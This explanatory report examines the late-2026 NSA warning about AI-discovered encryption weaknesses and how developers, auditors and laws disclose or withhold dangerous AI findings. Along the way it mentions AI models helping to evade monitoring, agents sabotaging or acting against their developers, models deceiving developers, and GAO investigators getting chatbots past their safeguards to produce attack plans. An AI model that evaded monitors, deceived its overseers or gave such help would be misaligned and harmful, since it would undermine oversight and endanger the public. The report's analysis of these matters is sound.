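*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking privately to the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but had not done so. The administration asked them to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, and it was kept secret for months.

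The first public rumours were about different research. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When* that in November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. On 26 November, *Nature* published a story speculating about a potentially devastating breakthrough. A cryptic post on X then pointed readers to the new website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of respected cryptographers who promised a statement. People took the panel's existence as a sign of catastrophe, although its members had formed it to give measured advice. By then there were also rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether problems with easily checked answers are also easy to solve.

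Anthropic published the lattice results on 30 November, and the panel found no practical threat to the standards. The proposed attack would need more computation than attacks already known. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin joked that it mattered little in practice to anyone without a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe.

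The lattice results are separate from the weaknesses that the government announced two days later. The rumours that AI companies were hiding something about encryption were right, but perhaps only by luck, much as Szilard was right about Joliot's secret experiments. The clues behind the rumours came from research that Anthropic was about to publish.

### What officials and companies said

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems, the government's most sensitive classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its reasons were that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. The NSA told operators to list every algorithm they relied on, assess the risk and start replacing the vulnerable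 ones. It warned that some devices check their own software with algorithms that are difficult or impossible to change after purchase.

The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement for a wider audience. They confirmed the discoveries but wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the faster transition in a separate statement. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

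Late on 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. That phrase could cover the published lattice papers, Anthropic's private disclosures or both. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, takes it to mean the lattice papers. If so, NIST had not addressed the private disclosures.

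Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, disclosed a little more. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as telling the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. The centre also said that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, which ruled out the lattice papers as the explanation.

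On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. In a joint statement on Anthropic's website (2026), they wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

| Who and when | Confirmed | Denied | Withheld |
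|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use | Nothing | The algorithms, the companies, the methods and the cost of an attack |
| NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office, 2 December | The same, and that the companies were American | An "immediate and widespread" threat | The same |
| NIST, 3 December | The need to review how long older encryption will last | That Anthropic's reported results undermine its post-quantum standards | Any detail of the undisclosed weaknesses |
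| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | They had found the weaknesses, which are mathematical, and the government had meant these | An immediate threat to the public, any effect on the post-quantum standards and any link to the lattice papers | The algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery |

Officials therefore revealed that the finding existed, what domain it was in and, only vaguely, how severe it was. They hid the mechanism and the name of the affected algorithm. An attacker needs that name, just as they need the name of a dangerous model.

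The denials also revealed information. Once the companies had cleared the post-quantum standards, suspicion fell on the older public-key algorithms, and no official source cleared RSA or elliptic curves. In the case about members of Congress, the NSA had told the court that it could not clear Persons A and B but refuse to answer about Person C, because the refusal would itself be revealing. In December the agency had to give different advice about different algorithms, because operators needed to know what to replace first, and readers began comparing the advice within hours.

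### Reading the list of algorithms

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic software for the Go programming language, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) on the day of the warning. He first argued that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since the news had come from AI companies. A faster quantum method would be a serious threat only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers, and nobody had announced such progress.

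He then looked at which algorithms the NSA told operators to search for. In its technical advisory, the NSA asks them to check particularly for algorithms missing from its two approved lists, and gives examples. These include all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, so they cover the very widely used 256-bit curves, such as P-256. Most algorithms in another group of examples also rely on curves of about that size. The examples do not include RSA.

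Valsorda also looked at what the NSA still allowed. Operators who update their root certificates, on which a system's other certificates depend, can use P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA. Some older equipment can even keep 2,048-bit RSA. He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", but that RSA and P-384 might do as a stopgap.

Ryan Hurst, who has worked on such migrations, trusts Valsorda's judgment but puts less weight on the list. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) pointed out that the NSA's earlier guidance specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same choices in the new advisory whether or not anyone had discovered an attack.

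The arithmetic of side signals applies to the NSA's list too. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that the 256-bit curves are the affected ones. If the NSA would have printed the same list whether or not they are, the chance stays at 30%. If it would have printed the list 90% of the time when they are affected and 60% of the time when they are not, the chance rises only to 39.1%. Hurst has the stronger argument here, since the NSA defined its list by what it had already left off its approved lists.

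Valsorda also had evidence that Hurst's objection does not cover. The NSA now accepted "hybrid" key exchange, which combines an older algorithm with a post-quantum one, though it had previously recommended against hybrids. Valsorda took this as a sign of great haste, because the hybrid he had in mind is the most widely available option. But this does little to identify which algorithm is weak, because that hybrid includes one of the 256-bit curves he suspects and relies on the post-quantum part for protection if the curve fails.

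There are also less alarming reasons for the NSA to hurry. AI is getting better at mathematics, and Hurst argued that the government knows how long it takes to change its own systems. For example, federal agencies had until December 2009 to add digital signatures to their internet domain names, and some federal domains still have none. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that a deadline under the NSA's existing post-quantum rules falls on 1 January, which may also explain the timing.

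Bellovin reached much the same conclusion as Valsorda. He added that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests that AI has made no progress on factoring. But he started from Valsorda's reading, which he called the best he had seen, so his agreement is not independent evidence.

People with better access also gave hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on X that his company had received a briefing and that this was "a big deal". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Prince told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. The source's claim supports Valsorda's guess, but readers cannot check it. No official statement has named the affected algorithm.

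Who was right made little difference to most defenders, because moving to post-quantum cryptography replaces both RSA and elliptic curves and so works whichever is weak. Kaminsky's broad fix similarly protected servers whose owners did not understand the flaw. Valsorda and Hurst both advised starting with post-quantum key exchange, because an eavesdropper can record messages today and decrypt them later if the encryption is broken.

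The government's decision not to name the algorithm mattered more to people who could not switch to post-quantum cryptography quickly. Post-quantum signatures were still less widely available than post-quantum key exchange, and Valsorda suggested falling back on RSA or P-384 where necessary. Someone who took Prince literally would see no point in switching from a small elliptic curve to RSA. If RSA and P-384 are indeed safe, that person would keep the weaker protection for longer because the government had not named the algorithm.

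### Conflicting tones and a falling market

The NSA wrote of "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other agencies denied an "immediate and widespread" one. The two statements can both be true because, as Matishak and Martin (2026) explain in *Feds*, the technical guidance was primarily for operators of the government's sensitive networks and their contractors. Some of those networks have to protect secrets for 75 years or more, by Bellovin's estimate, whereas he said he did not much care whether someone could read his Amazon purchases by then.

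The denial was also ambiguous. Valsorda noted that a threat can be immediate without being widespread if an attack is barely practical and only a few organisations can pay for it. An ordinary reader would probably take the denial to mean that there was no immediate threat.

Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, wrote that people were reading too much into the warnings. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that they still advised businesses to change quickly. Britain's cyber agency knew about the discovery and kept to its existing timetable, under which organisations with the most important systems should finish their priority work by the start of 2031.

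Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the warning. Bitcoin relies on public-key signatures to show who may spend a coin, and Prince's advice covered the kind it uses (Euronews, *Bitcoin plunges to two-year low after NSA warns AI discoveries threaten cryptography*, 2026). On Thursday 3 December the price dropped below $51,000, its lowest since August 2024 (Tangermann, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, 2026). The day's largest fall was almost 14%, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). The price then recovered to $54,264.75, still more than 8% down.

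By early Saturday 5 December, bitcoin's price had fallen below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

The warning cannot explain all of that month's fall. Bitcoin had already dropped from about $82,000 on 4 November (implied by Inquisitr's figures) to roughly $59,000 before Thursday (implied by AFP's), and it lost about $18,000 more by Saturday. Traders were also watching interest rates. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed Thursday's selling "in significant part" to the NSA's call, as quoted in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026).

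Even so, part of the loss probably came because holders could not tell from the announcement whether bitcoin's signatures were among the affected algorithms. No company can repair the network on its own. The bank Standard Chartered halved its forecast for bitcoin's price in 2027 to $100,000, warning that decentralised governance could slow the switch to new encryption.

The warning also brought some deadlines forward. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for switching their own systems to newer encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with earlier dates for critical systems. According to Soghoian, NIST said it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring older encryption. President Trump had already signed an order in June to speed up the transition, but the new deadlines and NIST's plan followed the discoveries.

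### The dispute over the handling

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe Saturday's announcements by the government and the companies as a coordinated effort to avoid repeating the confusion of the previous days. The White House promoted the companies' statement on X and one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called for the companies and the government to cooperate. An unnamed US official told the reporters that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not need to hoard food.

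Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, thought the wrong people were speaking publicly about the weaknesses. On 4 December, he complained that NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, had named no algorithm and had not linked to its statement from its home page or news pages. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Academic cryptographers had mostly kept quiet, and Soghoian understood that those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. If they spoke out, they risked losing access to news of the most important event of their careers.

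Soghoian feared that scraps of information would cause panic, which would lead to a rushed change of encryption. He compared this to the Y2K repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed update can take important systems down. He also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, though he had no evidence that it had. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but his agency had learned of it from the NSA, so his statement does not settle whether the NSA had known earlier.

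Mallory Knodel wrote in Tech Policy Press that she wished everyone had waited for Anthropic's lattice papers and the panel's assessment instead of engaging in "breathless commentary". She argued that the information environment can endanger trust in secure communications more than flaws in the algorithms do, and that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate".

Knodel published her article on 3 December, two days before Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement. She knew of the three agencies' statement but read it mainly as support for a transition already under way. She based her conclusion that "we are largely fine" on the panel's review of the lattice results. Waiting worked well in that case because Anthropic published the full results and independent experts assessed them at once. Nobody has set a date for publishing the undisclosed weaknesses, so readers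 who wait may learn nothing more.

Soghoian has the stronger argument about the secret findings, at least on who should speak. NIST could have said which replacements to prioritise, and whether its statement covered the private disclosures, without describing any attack. It is harder to say whether NIST should also have named the affected algorithm. If Valsorda guessed it correctly, foreign intelligence services can too, and withholding the name mainly confuses defenders. But withholding it still has some value if Hurst is right that the advisory reveals little.

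On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Neither the agency nor the companies publicly confirmed or denied the request, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The companies' statement two days later did not mention a pause, but it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies would have had less reason to cite this view if nobody had asked them to slow down.

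The government may want tighter control. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on such research by AI companies. The options include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on how commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, without saying publicly that it does so.

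### What a full refusal would have changed

The government and the companies could have refused to confirm or deny any discovery. They had said nothing since the summer, while few people needed to know. This became difficult when they wanted thousands of organisations to change their encryption early, because those organisations could not all act on a private briefing.

The NSA could still have urged haste and given quantum computers as the reason. That would not have confirmed to adversaries that a mathematical attack was worth looking for, and bitcoin would probably have fallen less. But officials had been giving that reason for years, and many organisations were in no hurry. Valsorda drew his conclusion about ordinary computers from the sentence about AI companies, and immediately began discussing how to drop the suspect curves wherever he had the authority. But that sentence would also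 have alerted a capable attacker.

It is uncertain how much the admission added. Hurst would have recommended most of the same steps without it, and the British kept their timetable despite knowing of the discovery. But the two companies that knew the most cut years off their own plans, and outsiders could not judge the risk in the same way without knowing that the discovery existed.

A refusal to confirm or deny would probably not have lasted long anyway. Cloudflare had received a briefing, the NSA had told the British, and the Financial Times traced the findings to OpenAI and Anthropic a day after the warning. Two AI companies rushing to replace their encryption would also have been a sign that something had been found.

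A full refusal to say whether there had been a discovery would also have stopped officials from correcting rumours, already circulating, that AI had broken RSA or was about to solve P versus NP. Agencies could not have said that the discovery posed no immediate and widespread threat, and the companies could not have told the public that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. Defenders would have had to choose replacements without knowing which were safe.

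## What AI audit reports and disclosure laws reveal about dangerous findings

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their encryption discoveries secret for months, but when they find a dangerous ability in one of their own models, they usually announce it. With each major model, leading developers publish a system card, a long report on how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. In it, they generally confirm which category of danger the model belongs to and leave out details that would help an attacker.

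According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers share many unpublished details of their tests with particular outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes.

### Confirming a danger by category

Anthropic has two categories for chemical and biological risk. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon.

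In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic had classified Mythos 5 the same way, but said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 only. It said, again with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons.

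A CB-1 judgment is close to the finding about Tern in the invented examples. Adversaries learn from it which models could help them, but they gain little. Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, and it released the related Fable 5.1 with safeguards against biological misuse. Confirming a finding for one model also hardly narrows an adversary's search when most of the best models share it, and other leading models are in a similar category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats Astra and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna as "High" in biology, the company's level for models that could give novices meaningful help with known threats.

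A first CB-2 finding would be more worth hiding, because it would set one model apart. But Anthropic has made such a finding hard to hide by publicly placing earlier models below CB-2. If it refused to confirm or deny CB-2 for its next model, readers would compare that refusal with the earlier cards and suspect that the model had reached CB-2. To avoid that suspicion, Anthropic would have needed to start refusing while all its models were still below the threshold.

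Outsiders also have trouble checking how close a model is to CB-2. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic's judgment depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

The categories can change. According to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on its overall risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted that the company's August 2026 report had narrowed the threshold for novel biological weapons to cover only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz thought this a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other routes to a weapon. A model that helps by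 another route could count as a clean case under the new definition without anyone hiding a result.

### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company said it had reached this conclusion the night before. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

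"Cannot rule out" means that the tests had not shown that Astra lacked the ability. Astra might have had it or fallen just short, or the testers might not have tried hard enough to find out. Like a refusal to confirm or deny, the phrase leaves both answers open. But someone who refuses to confirm or deny may know the answer, while OpenAI was reporting that it did not know.

The phrase still carries information, because a developer would not use it about a weak model. Suppose 10 of 100 models are Critical, and developers use the phrase about all 10 and about 15 of the other 90. A model described this way then has a 40% chance of being Critical, up from 10%.

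Before OpenAI had settled whether Astra met the threshold, it tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold, and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. An OpenAI vice president also explained the ability to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released Astra two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

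Delay, new safeguards and restricted access are all side signals, so OpenAI would have found it hard to keep refusing to confirm or deny the finding. The announcement was also fairly safe because Astra, like the invented model Petrel, was unreleased when OpenAI gave its warning, so adversaries could not use it without breaking in. Adversaries and defenders both had the 25 days between the warning and the confirmation to prepare.

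The system card describes in detail how severe the finding was. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a web browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a test version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the names of both products, their exact settings and how the attacks worked, because some systems might not yet have been fixed.

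The security laboratory Irregular, an outside auditor, got weaker results than OpenAI did on the best-protected targets. It reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. It also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against hardened systems, so a reader who had seen only Irregular's results might have doubted that Astra qualified. The results may differ because the two sets of tests used different targets and OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. Whether someone concludes that a model has a dangerous capability can therefore depend on which test results they have seen.

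OpenAI worded its judgment about biological risk more cautiously. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four tests of whether it could help novices, but two of those tests may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI therefore treats the model as High as a precaution, and wrote that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Saying that a developer "treats" a model as dangerous describes a decision about safeguards. It does not establish that the model could help a novice make a weapon, though a hurried reader may think it does.

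OpenAI withheld more about biology than about hacking. To test its safeguards, it wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It did not publish them because they might be information hazards, but it showed them to selected outside experts. It also published only a summary of an internal report on the safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged withholding the scenarios and the full report, so readers know that both exist.

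Astra's case is only partial evidence that developers will confirm bad news, because the first model to reach a Critical level is impressive as well as dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to reassure governments while persuading investors that their businesses were growing fast. In Grossman's example, by contrast, a seller with an empty box of apples has nothing to boast about. A developer may be less willing to confirm a finding that makes its model look both dangerous and badly made, such as a safeguard that anyone can get around.

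### Publishing the whole discovery

A developer can sometimes publish the full details of a hazard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a faster attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength, so its users would need keys twice as long for the same security. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, then published the method and code demonstrating it.

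This was safe because HAWK was still a candidate in a standards competition and nobody was relying on it. Anthropic wrote that researchers should now consider how to respond if an AI model found weaknesses that immediately affected real systems. By December, Anthropic faced roughly that problem, and it confirmed the discovery but withheld the method.

The July post may also help to date the secret discovery. Anthropic described the published attacks as "the strongest attacks we have found to date". If that covered its unpublished work, Anthropic found the weaknesses after 28 July and announced them in December, although neither company gave exact dates. If a developer routinely includes such a sentence, leaving it out would reveal that it had found a stronger attack.

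### What outside evaluators publish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety evidence, often sees material that the public does not. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR also wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR stressed that they had no editorial control.

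In a "redaction summary statement" near the start of the public report, METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company's redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers cannot see the redacted information, but METR has seen it and assures them that it would not change the result. The statement is a little like the 2017 ruling in which a judge said openly that the Secret Service had not used an exclusion. If METR includes such a statement whenever it truthfully can, readers will notice when a report lacks one.

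METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage its work. In a later review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons. For a report on the risks of automating AI research, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tries to mark any conclusion that depends on non-public evidence.

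METR here is like a judge who reads blacked-out pages in private, as Carney did with the FBI's files. But a judge can order an agency to hand over the pages, whereas METR depends on the developer's cooperation. These reviews also concerned sabotage and automated research, so they do not show what METR would publish if a developer redacted a finding about a biological weapon.

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes some results itself, as it did for Mythos Preview, and others appear in developers' system cards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an overview based on the institute's tests since November 2023. In Astra's system card, the institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. For example, Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. The institute reported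 that it had not tested whether Astra actually evades monitors and had been unable to complete tests of Astra working as an agent.

This openness matters because readers can easily misread a missing result. The auditor may have run out of time, or it may be withholding what it found. If the auditor truthfully says that it did not finish the test, readers know that it is not withholding a result. An auditor that wanted to hide findings by leaving out results would also have to leave out the reason, even when it had only run out of time.

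The institute had faced a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not verify the final version, and objected that the public, which knew about the weakness, had to rely on OpenAI's word that it was fixed.

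Some results in Astra's card are surprisingly specific. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tests whether models can help someone get around companies' checks on DNA orders. A version of Astra without the usual refusals gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both of the test's criteria, although experts doubted that it would work well in practice. OpenAI published the score and the doubts without describing the answer. This warned DNA makers that their checks need attention, but risked alerting attackers too. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reported that four private firms had found no serious way around its safeguards, but it did not name the firms, so readers cannot judge their skill.

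The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has been most open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it publicly reported that attackers could hijack DeepSeek's models far more easily than American ones. The public has more often learned about the centre's work on American models from their developers. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The company said it had fixed them within one business day, so hiding them by then would have protected hardly anyone.

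### A public auditor that named the chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had its investigators pose as ordinary users of AI products. GAO named the products in *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, and reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced feasible information for attacks that would harm national security and the economy.

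Two of the chatbots gave information on building and detonating a bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The third gave a plan for attacking the electrical grid with a drone, and the fourth gave a plan for attacking it with firearms. Each took less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards every time, some of which removed information or suspended accounts, but they got past them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

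GAO was concerned that the chatbots could assemble existing information into a workable plan within hours, when a person might need weeks or months. Whether that counts as material help is a matter of judgement, since a patient attacker could have found the same facts, but a plan with targets, timing and methods saves a good deal of work. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, emphasised that the safeguards had failed to stop the chatbots from producing such plans.

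GAO did not disclose which plan came from which chatbot, and labeled the four products Platforms A to D in its table of results. Its summary describes the methods of getting past the safeguards only as common, and does not identify the suggested targets.

The letters hide less than they seem to. Because all four chatbots failed, readers know that each gave usable information, but not which kind. With nothing else to go on, the chance that any given chatbot produced a bomb plan is 50%, and the chance that it produced the drone plan is 25%. If only one had failed, the letters would have left the three developers whose chatbots passed under suspicion and given the fourth some cover, but here no chatbot passed.

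Hiding which chatbots gave GAO help with a bomb does little to stop an attacker, who would have to try at most three others before reaching one that did. Anyone could have tried all four anyway. Hiding the prompts is more useful, because the attacker then has to work them out.

GAO could publish so much partly because it did not depend on the developers for access. It covertly tested products that anyone can use. An auditor that wants to examine an unreleased model usually has to accept the developer's terms.

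### The government's secret testing framework

The US government also tests AI models before release, through a programme that is voluntary for developers. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's central role in the programme. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the official did not say which companies were taking part.

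The deputy director confirmed that the programme existed but left out the companies' names. This was not a Glomar response, as there is no sign of a formal refusal to confirm or deny that any particular company was a member. The omission still has a similar effect for someone who asks about one company, though a company can easily undo it by disclosing its own membership. In its August warning about Astra, OpenAI had already promised to work with government agencies on testing the model.

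The framework for these tests was also secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under FOIA on 7 August and sued less than a month later. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as a framework the White House could use to review advanced models. In its lawsuit, the group called the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

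*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government first sent 132 pages, which revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the terms on which AI companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. But the office also supplied a *Vaughn* index, the list that describes each withheld document. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index covers 30 records and 60 pages:

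| Record | Length | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming trusted partners | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice. The office argued that the lists of partners came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

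This was an acknowledged withholding, and it revealed that the framework runs to seven pages. It also showed that the government was naming trusted partners to laboratories five weeks before the date on the framework, so the programme was apparently running before its rules were final. A Glomar response would have concealed all of this, but it would have been awkward to defend because officials had already discussed the programme in public.

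The index is less clear about GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny notes that the index lists no record described as the terms for joining. Such a record may not exist, or the office's search may have missed it, so someone who asked about those terms gets almost no answer.

None of the four requests was for test results on a particular model. If a reporter used FOIA to ask whether the government had found that Tern could help with a biological weapon, an agency might well refuse to confirm or deny it. The agency could argue that an answer would point adversaries to Tern, and a court would probably ask only whether that argument was plausible. The dispute over the framework shows that the government will admit to having rules, but no one has yet tested whether it will admit to having findings.

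### What California requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these larger developers release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Catastrophic risks include expert-level help with a biological weapon, if that help could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

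The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

That last phrase could let a developer hide that a finding exists. If Tern's developer removed a result and explained that it had "redacted a biological finding for public safety", readers would learn nearly everything the redaction was meant to hide. The law seems to allow a vaguer description in such a case, perhaps only that the developer has removed some test results. It does not specify whether a developer could leave out the description altogether.

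Redacting consistently would be harder to justify. To keep a redaction from revealing a finding, the developer would also have to redact the biological results of its clean models. But the law permits only necessary redactions, and a clean result is not dangerous in itself. The developer would have to argue, as the NSA did about Persons A, B and C, that it must hide the harmless answers to protect the harmful one. American courts accept this argument under FOIA, where they have developed the Glomar response over decades. SB 53 has no clause on confirming or denying, so a California judge might not extend the argument to a company.

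The law also forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not announce that Tern was clean. It might even break this rule by publishing a reassuring summary that leaves out the worst result without saying so. SB 53 may therefore let a developer carefully refuse to answer, but not respond as if a record did not exist, as FOIA's exclusions allow agencies to do.

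A developer has much more freedom to withhold findings before it releases a model, because SB 53 does not require a public report on an unreleased model. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A developer could therefore lawfully keep a finding about an unreleased Tern from the public while the state knew about it.

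Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals, much as federal agencies publish how often they use FOIA exclusions. A dangerous capability finding, such as an auditor's discovery that Tern could help with a weapon, is not usually an incident, because the definition mostly covers actual harm. The definition does also include a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

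### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows the California law and takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report on new models, but they can make redactions for reasons similar to those California allows. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Much as in California, a developer might therefore be able to obscure a finding in a public report, but could not lawfully deny it.

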